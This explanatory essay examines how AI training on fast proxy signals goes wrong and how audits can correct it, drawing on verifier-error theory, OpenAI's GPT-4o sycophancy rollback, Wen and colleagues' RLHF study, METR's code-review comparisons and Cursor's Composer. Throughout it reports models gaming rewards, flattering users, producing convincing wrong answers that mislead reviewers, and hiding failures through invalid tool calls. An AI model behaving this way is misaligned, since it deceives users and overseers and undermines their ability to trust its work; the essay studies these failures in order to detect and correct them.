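A proxy can also fail by rewarding a means as though it were an end. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy is correct except that it gives an intermediate state a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100, but the agent must then wait about 1,000 steps before it can try again. Pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 per step. Under the proxy, staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step, so the optimal policy never leaves it.

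*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering how much information the proxy contains about the true reward. Unless that is an astronomical number of bits, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy causes a catastrophe. The paper also proves that, for any amount of information, some proxy improves on the current situation if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. This agrees with the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where optimising an imperfect proxy helps.

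### When a verifier accepts wrong answers

Unit tests and answer keys usually return only "accept" or "reject", so over-optimisation takes a different form. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse it with two quantities. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on a verifier's verdicts.) Let p be the fraction of outputs that the verifier accepts, and q the fraction of accepted outputs that are in fact wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct output, then

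correctness = p(1 − q)

Training rewards p, the share of changes that the fast signal accepts, and ignores q, the share of accepted changes that are wrong. Suppose a coding agent starts with p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, so that 30% of its changes are correct. After training, p = 0.8 and q = 0.7. The average reward has risen from 0.6 to 0.8, but the share of correct changes has fallen to 24% (0.8 × 0.3), and accepted errors have risen from 30% of all changes to 56%.

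A growing q doesn't always reduce correctness, because a growing p can make up for it. Correctness falls when

p × growth rate of q > (1 − q) × growth rate of p

The left side is the correctness lost as the mix of accepted outputs gets worse, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more outputs.

The next step is to find out what makes q grow. Moya and colleagues divide outputs into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones. For each group, they calculate the change in the policy's parameters that would raise the group's probability fastest in proportional terms. These changes are vectors, or arrows in the space of parameters. Call them g for correct outputs, h for accepted errors and r for rejected outputs. The ratio of accepted errors to correct outputs then grows at the proportional rate

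p(1 − p) × [(h − g)·(g − r) + q × |h − g|²]

The dot stands for a product that is positive when two arrows point in roughly the same direction and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions.

The term q × |h − g|² is the "hack bias". Accepted errors make up a fraction q of the rewarded outputs, so they influence each update in proportion to q. The hack bias is never negative, and if the arrows stay the same, it grows with q, so accepted errors can help produce more accepted errors.

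The term (h − g)·(g − r) is the "correctness-to-hack leakage". It is positive when the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct outputs. For example, a coding agent's rejected patches may fail because they ignore the inputs named in the bug report. Paying attention to those inputs makes correct patches more likely, but it may increase the likelihood of patches that handle only those inputs by even more. Leakage is negative when learning to do the task properly makes such shortcuts less likely.

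Moya and colleagues first tested the formula on a small simulated policy that chose responses from a fixed list, with p starting at two-thirds. In the main setting, leakage began at −1 and hack bias at 4q. When q started at 0.1, the sum was −0.6, and correctness and reward rose together. When q started at 0.3, the sum was +0.2, so q grew from the start, and correctness rose for a while and then fell. When q started at 0.5, correctness fell throughout. But the initial share of errors isn't enough to predict the outcome. When they kept the starting q at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected responses, leakage became strongly negative and correctness rose throughout.

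They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint produced a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment shows that a model can earn nearly perfect reward while getting almost every answer wrong, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice, because the model was small and the task was built to make cheating easy.

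### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot, in general, use training records alone to determine whether the verifier has accepted errors, which outputs those errors are, or how to reduce them without losing correct outputs. This holds even if the records include every prompt, output, verifier verdict and version of the policy's parameters.

The proof about detection compares two possible worlds with the same policy, prompts and verifier. In one, every output the verifier accepts is correct, while in the other some are wrong. Both training runs start from the same parameters, so with the same random draws they produce the same first outputs. The verifier gives those outputs the same rewards, so the updates are also the same, and this repeats at every later step. Because the two runs leave identical records, an alarm that uses only the record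 must go off equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Knowing that accepted errors exist doesn't help a program identify them. If a world contains both correct outputs and accepted errors, swapping their labels gives a second world that also contains accepted errors and produces the same record. Any verdict the program reaches from the record about a particular accepted output is right in one world and wrong in the other, so in at least one of them its chance of being wrong is at least half.

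The same swap means that no remedy is guaranteed to work. Suppose that 24% of outputs are correct and 56% are errors that the verifier accepts, and that an adjustment to training cuts those errors to 50% without reducing the correct outputs. In the swapped world, where 56% of outputs are correct and 24% are accepted errors, the same adjustment cuts the correct outputs to 50% without reducing the errors. The developer can't tell which world she is in, even with more verdicts from the same verifier.

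### Which assumptions matter

The swapped world is often absurd. For example, a function that sorts any list might count as wrong, while one that returns a memorised answer counts as right. The proofs allow this because they assume no knowledge of correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. Anyone who understands the task can rule out such a world, and so can a program that recognises memorised answers. Moya and colleagues accept that monitors may succeed on particular tasks. Prior knowledge can remove the obstacle, but the developer must still show that her adjustment pushes training in the right direction.

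The assumption that the verifier never rejects correct work matters less. It is false for some tests, although such cases were rare in METR's sample. If the verifier does reject correct outputs, they still count towards total correctness. Correctness can then fall even while accepted errors become rarer, because the policy may abandon good solutions that earn no reward. Dropping the assumption doesn't fix the problem with the record either, because it adds possible cases without ruling out the ones that caused the problem.

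Moya and colleagues also assume that the verifier stays the same throughout training. In practice, a developer may add tests after finding a fault. This can suddenly change p and q even if the policy hasn't changed, and the growth formula doesn't cover such jumps. The new tests also add information about correctness that the old record lacked, because somebody had to know what they should check.

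A penalty on KL divergence adds no information about which outputs the fast signal wrongly accepts. If K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, the share of all outputs that are accepted errors can change by at most √(K ÷ 2). With K = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points. With K = 4, the limit exceeds 100 points, so it places no restriction on the share. Even a tight limit restricts only the size of the change, and the errors may still increase.

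Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty for straying from the base policy can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The penalty compares the situations the two policies reach as well as the actions they take. Its proper strength depends on how closely the proxy and the true reward correlate under the base policy, and a developer needs some trusted judgements to measure that. This result doesn't conflict with the impossibility proofs, because they assume the developer has no trusted judgements.

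A second fast signal helps if its errors differ from the verifier's. For the agent with p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, hidden tests that catch 80% of the accepted errors and never reject a correct change would reject 56% of the accepted changes. The developer would then know that q is at least 56%. Among the changes that pass both sets of tests, the share of errors would fall to about 32%. But she needs to know that the hidden tests don't reject correct work. Otherwise, a disagreement between the two sets shows only that at least one is wrong.

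If she then trains on both sets of tests, they become a single, stricter verifier. The policy can learn to produce errors that both sets miss, and the new training record, like the old one, can't expose those errors. An audit shows whether a particular output is correct and so rules out every possible world that disagrees with that result. Moya and colleagues therefore base their correction on audits.

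## What has happened when fast signals stood in for careful judgement?

In theory, a fast signal can keep rising while quality falls, and nobody could tell from the training record alone. The practical evidence comes from a few cases where someone applied a slower check to outputs that scored well on a fast signal.

To show that training on a fast signal did harm, somebody must compare the model before and after training and find that its outputs got worse or that its errors became harder to catch. The evidence is stronger if a second copy of the model, trained on a better signal, doesn't show the same damage. A disagreement between the fast signal and careful judgement isn't enough, because incomplete tests will accept some bad code even from a programmer who has never seen them.

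### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the training. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a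 thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how a reasonable signal can do this. Suppose a user describes a rash plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer wins by 0.70 to 0.58. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.55. The order switches when the weight on thumbs ratings passes one-third, although neither signal has changed.

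OpenAI had a slower check. Before each release, experienced staff spend time talking to the new model to find problems that automated evaluations might miss. Some of them said that this version "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, though the company had been discussing that risk for some time. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test that compared the reactions of a small group of users who tried the new model with those of users who had the old one.

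OpenAI overruled the testers and released the update because users had reacted positively, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision was understandable. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, and remarks that odd-seeming models are common and that relying on a qualitative impression feels risky. But none of the release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, so the number of favourable signals was misleading. The A/B test was also weak evidence about sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and the update had just trained the model to attract favourable ones.

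*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users complained the model had become fawning. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The correction was quick for delayed feedback, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

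Training made the model worse, since the previous version behaved better, but neither postmortem gives a figure for how much more sycophantic it became. It is also uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed, because the update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs data, which would have isolated the effect of that data.

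Afterwards, OpenAI said it would let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B test results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers before some releases, and said it was revising its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. These changes give careful judgement more power to overrule the metrics. They would have helped in April only if OpenAI had been willing to stop a release because a few testers vaguely sensed that something was wrong.

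### Answers that convince hurried reviewers

An earlier experiment measured the kind of loss that OpenAI's postmortems did not quantify. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks where they could check whether the outputs were correct, then asked people to judge those outputs under a time limit. The models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters.

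In the first task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established the right answers. In the second task, the model wrote programs for difficult algorithmic problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

Wen and colleagues did three training runs, each with a different fast signal. Two runs used reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. The third run, for programming, gave a reward of 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. The team chose this rule to imitate human reviewers, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per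 program in a pilot study.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They judged outputs for 250 questions in each task without knowing whether each output came from a model before or after training. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

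| Training run | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

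Correctness hardly improved in any of the three runs. The evaluators approved more outputs because the wrong ones had become more convincing. With the task-specific reward model, they ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than random guessing.

The trained reading model's answers contained made-up statistics and quotations that people found persuasive, while those made up by the earlier model were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Its arguments for wrong answers were also consistent, while the earlier model's sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model's code was hard to follow, so reviewers relied on three to five tests of their own. Its incorrect programs could pass all of these tests, while the earlier model's typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed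 only 26.8% of the full set of tests, against 58.3% for the earlier model's, but only the trained model's program misled the reviewer.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. A handful of gullible people don't explain it either, because in each run at least 71% of the evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained.

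Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. The fast signals were therefore at fault, not reinforcement learning itself. This comparison makes the experiment the clearest evidence among these cases that training caused damage. Training on the fast signals mainly damaged oversight. It left the models about as accurate as before but made a reviewer's approval a less reliable sign that their work was correct.

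For programming, the true reward is also an automated check. Running 34 tests takes a computer only slightly longer than running two, so the harmful signal and the better one were both fast, but the better one covered more of the task.

The usual way of validating a proxy, comparing it with human judgement, would have missed this problem. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation between one evaluator and another was only slightly higher, at 0.63, so a developer could reasonably have concluded that the two tests were nearly as good as a second evaluator. But the evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with the full set of tests. They matched the two-test reward more closely because the evaluators were using much the same shortcut.

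Another approach, tried by Wen and colleagues, is to use a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of error. In earlier research, the detector had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but on Wen and colleagues' model it did little better than chance.

The experiment is limited as evidence about audits, because the team designed the programming reward to share the weaknesses of quick review and didn't test reviewers who had hours to work. But more time alone may not be enough. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, yet evaluators' errors rose most in that run.

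### Passing the tests and passing review

Maintainers of real software are less constrained than Wen and colleagues' evaluators because they know the project and can take as long as they like. METR's 2025 comparison of tests with careful review came close to these conditions, but METR's own staff did the reviewing. METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The original developers took 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's changes passed the developers' tests 38% of the time.

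The staff then reviewed 15 of the changes in detail and found none that the projects could merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. Of those four, one had faulty core functions, three had documentation problems, and all had inadequate tests written by the agent. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a test-passing change, about a third of the time the original author had spent on the whole task. Problems with documentation, formatting and the agent's own tests were roughly as common among the changes that passed as among those that failed, so test results were of little use in predicting them.

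The sample was very small, as readers of *METR Research Update*, the LessWrong version of the post, pointed out. One added that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was perhaps the most notorious model for ignoring what users wanted and gaming checks when it wrote code. METR had looked for such gaming. The agent couldn't see the tests, and the reviewers confirmed that none of its changes contained code written specially to satisfy them. METR also excluded several runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

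METR's 2026 study addressed much of the criticism by testing five models on 95 tasks and having the projects' maintainers review the changes. The agents' changes passed the tests 34.9 percentage points more often than maintainers accepted them. Maintainers also rejected some human work, and correcting for this reduced the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. These figures imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers accepted their changes on about 23%, or about 33% after the correction.

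The correction treats the maintainers' 32% rejection rate for human changes as noise, which could be too generous or too harsh to the agents. The projects had already merged those changes, so maintainers might have approved some because they recognised them. If so, the approval rate for human changes was too high, and the real gap between tests and review is smaller than 24.2 points. Other features of the study favoured the agents. METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed automated tests, asked them to overlook any missing tests, and removed stray debugging files that the agents had left behind.

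Each maintainer reviewed a different set of changes, so the study doesn't show how often two maintainers would agree on the same one. METR checked whether maintainers became stricter or more lenient when they saw the same bug again with a different fix, and found no sign of either. The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Because Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, a strict reviewer could account for part of that variation.

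The maintainers gave a reason for each rejection and also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable. When METR counted every change that was more than 80% of the way there as acceptable, the uncorrected gap narrowed from 34.9 points to 23.8. The need for finishing touches therefore explains some of the gap, but not most of it.

METR also expressed the difference as a *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that an agent completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most recent model in the study, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgements. METR warns that the estimates are unstable, because most tasks in the benchmark take people similar amounts of time, but it considers the large difference between them reliable.

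These two studies show only a gap between two measures. METR didn't train the agents or compare any model before and after training on tests. If training on tests were causing the gap, it might widen from one model to the next, and there is a faint sign of this. The rate of acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test pass rate. But this difference isn't statistically significant at the 5% level, and it falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only the models that were the best available at their release are counted.

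Results for individual models don't settle the matter either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, and maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests but failed to fix the bug. Training on tests could have caused this, or maintainers could have found more failures because they reviewed more passing changes, 51 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 30 from the earlier model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later improved mainly in code quality, which the tests don't measure, so whatever its developer did in training, test results and maintainers' judgements don't have to diverge.

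### Training on users' reactions

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes what happened when the company trained Composer, its own coding model, directly on what users did. The account is entirely self-reported, and Daily Dose of Data Science dates it to March 2026.

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' work with the current version of Composer and turns their reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, runs automated evaluations to check for serious deterioration and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so the data is on-policy (generated by the model being trained) or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation.

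Cursor reports that training improved Composer 1.5 in A/B tests. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Like the reward, these measures draw on what users do soon after an edit. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up, but it may still contain something that a maintainer would reject. Cursor reports no expert review of the code, so its results don't measure any gap between users' reactions and careful judgement.

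Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and those failures weren't counted. Suppose it succeeds at 60 tasks out of 100 and fails at 40. If 30 of the failures become invalid calls and are discarded, its recorded success rate rises from 60% to 86% (60 out of 70), although users get no more working code. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

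The second exploit was subtler, because users do want the agent to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking the user a question instead of making a risky edit. Suppose an accepted edit earns +1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of acceptance then has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking is the better choice. A quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses containing edits began to fall. Jackson and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. They say the share would otherwise have dropped steeply.

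In GPT-4o's case, users' reactions were themselves a poor guide to quality, while Composer's exploits came from how Cursor converted reactions into rewards. A broken tool call could help the model without anyone liking it, because the example never reached the stage where a reaction could count. Auditing how users judged completed edits would not have revealed this exploit, so the developer had to look at what was missing from the data.

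Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation but is harder to get away with, because real users have work to finish and object when the model cheats. Each exploit then serves as a bug report. This is plausible for a coding agent that stops editing, since users notice when no code arrives, but less so for faults that users enjoy or can't see, such as the flattery that GPT-4o's first users liked.

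Cursor's account describes damage from training, since Composer learned both exploits while optimising the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't say how much worse the product became before the fixes, and their A/B results suggest that users were better off overall. The case is also some evidence that training on fast signals can work when people watch the model's behaviour and repair the reward. Cursor expects its agents to do longer tasks in future. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would judge a complete result.

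### Where fast grading has tracked experts

The best evidence in favour of fast grading comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by an OpenAI team. The team assembled tasks from 44 occupations, such as nursing, law and engineering, and had experienced professionals complete them. Other professionals then compared an AI model's work with the human's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one. Each comparison took over an hour on average. With nine comparisons for each of the 220 published tasks, evaluating one model took roughly a year of one person's working time.

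The team therefore built an automated grader from GPT-5 and measured how often it agreed with the experts. Preferring the AI model's work scores 1, preferring the human's scores 0, and a tie scores 0.5. Then

agreement = average of (1 − |expert's score − grader's score|)

The grader's agreement with experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% among the experts themselves. By this measure, replacing an expert with the grader lowers agreement by about five percentage points.

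The scale makes the two scores look closer than they are. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, since it would never be more than half a point away from the expert. The grader scores 15.7 points above that floor and a second expert scores 20.8, so the grader's margin is about three-quarters of the expert's. That is still impressive for a program that replaces an hour of professional work.

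Patwardhan and colleagues recommend the grader as a cheaper proxy, not a full substitute. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't judge them reliably, for instance because they required internet access or a programming language other than Python. The grader also agreed less well with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own answers. If OpenAI used the grader to train a successor to GPT-5, it would be relying on the grader for the outputs on which it agrees least with experts.

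Average agreement also counts every disagreement equally, however serious. When other experts reviewed tasks where GPT-5 had lost to the human professional, they considered about 3% of its failures catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. A grader could miss all of these and its average agreement would barely fall.

RAND, a research organisation, reports similar results for open-ended questions. Its automated graders had average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points. The best grader did at least as well as a small pilot group of people and took several orders of magnitude less time and money. Those people were not experts, so the comparison shows that the grader can replace cheap human grading but gives little evidence about whether it can replace an audit.

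Neither result shows what would happen if a developer trained a model against the grader. Wen and colleagues' two-test reward also agreed with their evaluators nearly as well as the evaluators agreed with each other, yet the model trained on it still learned to mislead them. The GDPval team did optimise lightly against a grader. They had GPT-5 produce four versions of its work, used another copy of GPT-5 to pick the best, and prompted the model to check its formatting and accuracy. Human experts then preferred its work five percentage points more often. Because the team changed the prompt and the selection together, the judge's own contribution is unknown. Choosing the best of four is also very light selection, near the start of Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation curves, where even an imperfect proxy usually helps.

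## How can a few audits correct many cheap scores?

A developer can judge a policy by averaging the fast scores for all its outputs, but those scores may be consistently too high. Averaging the audit verdicts avoids this error but relies on a small sample, because only a few outputs are audited. A standard statistical method combines the two by using the audits to estimate how far off the fast scores are on average, then correcting their overall average by that amount.

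### Measuring the fast signal's error

The corrected estimate is

average fast score on all outputs + average of (audit − fast score) on the audited outputs

Suppose a coding agent writes 10,000 changes and 80% of them pass the tests. Maintainers review a random sample of 200 from all 10,000. They find that 30 of the 200, or 15%, passed the tests but are unacceptable, and that every acceptable change passed. The share of acceptable changes in the sample is therefore 15 percentage points lower than the share that passed. Subtracting this difference from the overall pass rate of 80% gives an estimated 65% of acceptable changes among all 10,000.

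This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over all the random samples the developer could draw. If the true share of acceptable changes is A and the tests pass a share F, the average difference in a random sample has an expected value of A − F. Adding F gives A, however poor the tests are. If A is 65%, tests that passed every change would give an expected estimate of 100% − 35% = 65%, and tests that failed every change would give 0% + 65% = 65%.

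Better tests make the estimate more precise. The tests cover all 10,000 changes, so the only sampling error comes from the audited differences:

standard error = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of audits)

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.36, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The 200 verdicts alone have a standard deviation of 0.48, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points. Reaching 2.5 points with audits alone would take about 357 audits, so the test results save roughly 157 audits, or more than 300 hours at two hours each.

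A bad enough fast signal makes the estimate less precise. If the developer replaced the tests with coin tosses, the standard error would rise to 4.9 points, which is worse than ignoring the coin. A weight w solves this:

average audit + w × (average fast score on all outputs − average fast score on the audited outputs)

With w = 1 this is the original formula, and with w = 0 it uses only the audits. The best weight is the covariance of the two signals divided by the variance of the fast score. For the coin it is 0, and for the tests it is about 0.8, which improves the standard error only slightly. At the best weight,

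variance = variance from audits alone × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the fast signal and the audits. In this example r is 0.68, so the variance falls by 46%. With r = 0.9 it would fall by 81%, and 200 audits would be as informative as about 1,050. Some variance remains unless the correlation is perfect, and only more audits can reduce it. Running the tests on another million changes wouldn't help.

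The sample must be random and the audits correct on average, as when audits are the only training signal. If maintainers wrongly rejected a tenth of the good changes, the estimate would settle around 58.5% instead of 65%. The audited outputs must also be kept out of the fast signal's training data. A reward model that has memorised 200 verdicts will match all of them, so its measured error will be zero however badly it scores everything else.

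### A corrected score for each output

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each output, not just an average. If every output has the same chance ε of an audit, an unaudited output keeps its fast score, and an audited one gets

fast score + (audit − fast score) ÷ ε

Dividing the correction by ε, the probability of an audit, makes each audited output also correct for similar outputs that nobody checked. Suppose ε is 1% and the proxy gives a score of 1 to a wrong output that an audit would score 0. Without an audit, the output keeps its score of 1. With an audit, it scores 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.01 = −99. In 100 such cases there are, on average, 99 scores of 1 and one of −99, which add up to zero, the same total as if every case had been audited.

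The same holds for every kind of output, including tricks the developer has never heard of. A policy that maximises its average corrected score therefore maximises audited quality, and it gains nothing on average by fooling the tests.

The correction adds noise. DeepSeek's run scored 512 answers per step. If 1% of those answers were audited and 15% were accepted errors, a step would contain about five audits, and usually none or one of them would find an accepted error. The average corrected score for one step would have a standard error of about 17 percentage points, almost entirely because the number of −99 scores would vary from step to step. Averaging over 100 steps would reduce this to 1.7 points, but the policy changes during those steps.

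Rare tricks are even harder to correct. A trick that appears in one output in 10,000 would turn up about once every 20 steps, but an auditor would see it only about once every 2,000 steps. In the meantime, training would reward it about 100 times. The eventual −99 would cancel those rewards if the policy stayed the same, but each reward makes the trick more common, so the policy has already changed by the time the penalty arrives. The correction makes each update right on average, but it doesn't guarantee a good policy at any particular moment.

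A developer also can't simply put these scores into DeepSeek's training loop, where an answer's advantage depends on the rewards of its whole group. Suppose a group of 16 answers has ten that the verifier accepted, five that it rejected and one audited error with a score of −99. The mean is −5.6 and the standard deviation is 24. The audited error gets an advantage of −3.9, but the five rejected answers get +0.23, so the update makes them more likely.

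The correction also stops being unbiased. In the 99 cases out of 100 where nobody audits the error, its advantage is about +0.7, and the −3.9 it gets when audited is far too small to cancel that. The solution is to calculate one set of advantages from the trusted scores and another from the fast scores, then combine the resulting updates, as *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does.

### From estimating averages to training models

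This kind of correction predates its use in AI. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) traces it to research on missing data and causal inference. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the problem Amodei and colleagues posed in 2016, has the same structure.

In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference*, a general framework for combining a model's predictions with a small set of trusted labels. As Frankel and colleagues describe it, the basic version uses a weight of 1, and a second paper from the same year chooses the weight that minimises the variance. Both were designed to estimate statistical quantities, often in a single calculation. Training a neural network takes thousands of small updates, so later methods apply the correction to each one:

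update from human labels + w × (update from AI labels on the other examples − update from AI labels on the human-labelled examples)

A 2025 method called PP-SSL, by Shoham and colleagues, does this and adjusts w during training to reduce the noise.

*DeDPO* applies the idea to text-to-image models. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of outputs, each labelled to show which is better, without a separate reward model. People label some of the pairs and an AI model labels all of them. The training loss is the average loss under the AI labels, plus the average of the human-label loss minus the AI-label loss on the pairs that people labelled.

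Pham and colleagues show that this is the same as changing the labels. A pair with only an AI label keeps it, while a pair with both gets

AI label + (all pairs ÷ human-labelled pairs) × (human label − AI label)

This uses the per-output formula again, so if people have labelled a quarter of the pairs, the multiplier is 4. When the AI prefers the second image (a label of 1) and the person prefers the first (0), the pair gets a label of 1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3. With a label below 0, the loss can fall without limit as the model becomes more certain of the person's choice, so a flexible model trained for too long could concentrate on a few disputed pairs.

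In their main experiments, Pham and colleagues started with 5,000 human-labelled pairs of images. They kept 1,250 of the labels and replaced the rest with labels from Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can interpret images. They trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, and scored the generated images with PickScore, an automatic measure of human preference.

| Training labels | PickScore, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore, SDXL |
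|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

With the correction, a quarter of the human labels did about as well as all of them. The correction also made it safer to use large amounts of AI labelling. With about 1,200 human labels, uncorrected training on Stable Diffusion 1.5 peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI-labelled pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. Corrected training stayed between 21.89 and 21.96.

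These differences are small, and the tables give no margins of error. On a second dataset, uncorrected training scored slightly higher than corrected training for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (21.69 against 21.66). In a comparison on 200 prompts, another AI model preferred the corrected SDXL's images to those of the version trained on all the human labels, by about 57% to 30% on both general preference and visual appeal. PickScore and the AI judge are both fast signals, so the results don't show that people would see the same improvement.

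The theory behind *DeDPO* requires the AI labeller to have learned from different data than the policy. A policy that labels its own training pairs breaks this requirement, because it has already been trained on the human labels. The differences between its labels and the human ones then shrink towards zero, and the correction based on them disappears. An independent labeller can be fairly inaccurate, because the error it adds to the policy is proportional to the fourth power of the labeller's own error. Halving the labeller's error cuts the added error by a factor of 16.

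### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

An unbiased correction can be very noisy when human labels are scarce. Frankel and colleagues prove that with n human-labelled examples per update, the variance of an unbiased update of this kind can't fall below S ÷ n, where S is the part of the variation in the human-label updates that the AI labels don't predict. The same limit applied in the example with 10,000 code changes, where more test results couldn't make up for too few audits.

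*ABC-Align* gets below this limit by allowing some bias. It applies only a fraction a of the correction for the AI labels' average error. If that error is B, the remaining bias is (1 − a) × B. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, and when AI labels are plentiful it is smallest at

a = B² ÷ (B² + S ÷ n)

The expected squared error is then a × S ÷ n. The method makes the full correction when the AI labels are badly biased, because a is close to 1, and makes little correction when they have almost no bias, because a is close to 0.

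The formula also works for a simple average. In the example with 200 audits, the tests overstated quality by 15 points, so the best a is about 97%. If wrong passes and wrong failures had nearly cancelled, the tests might have overstated quality by only one point. With S unchanged, the best a would then be 14%, and the typical error would fall from 2.5 points to 0.9.

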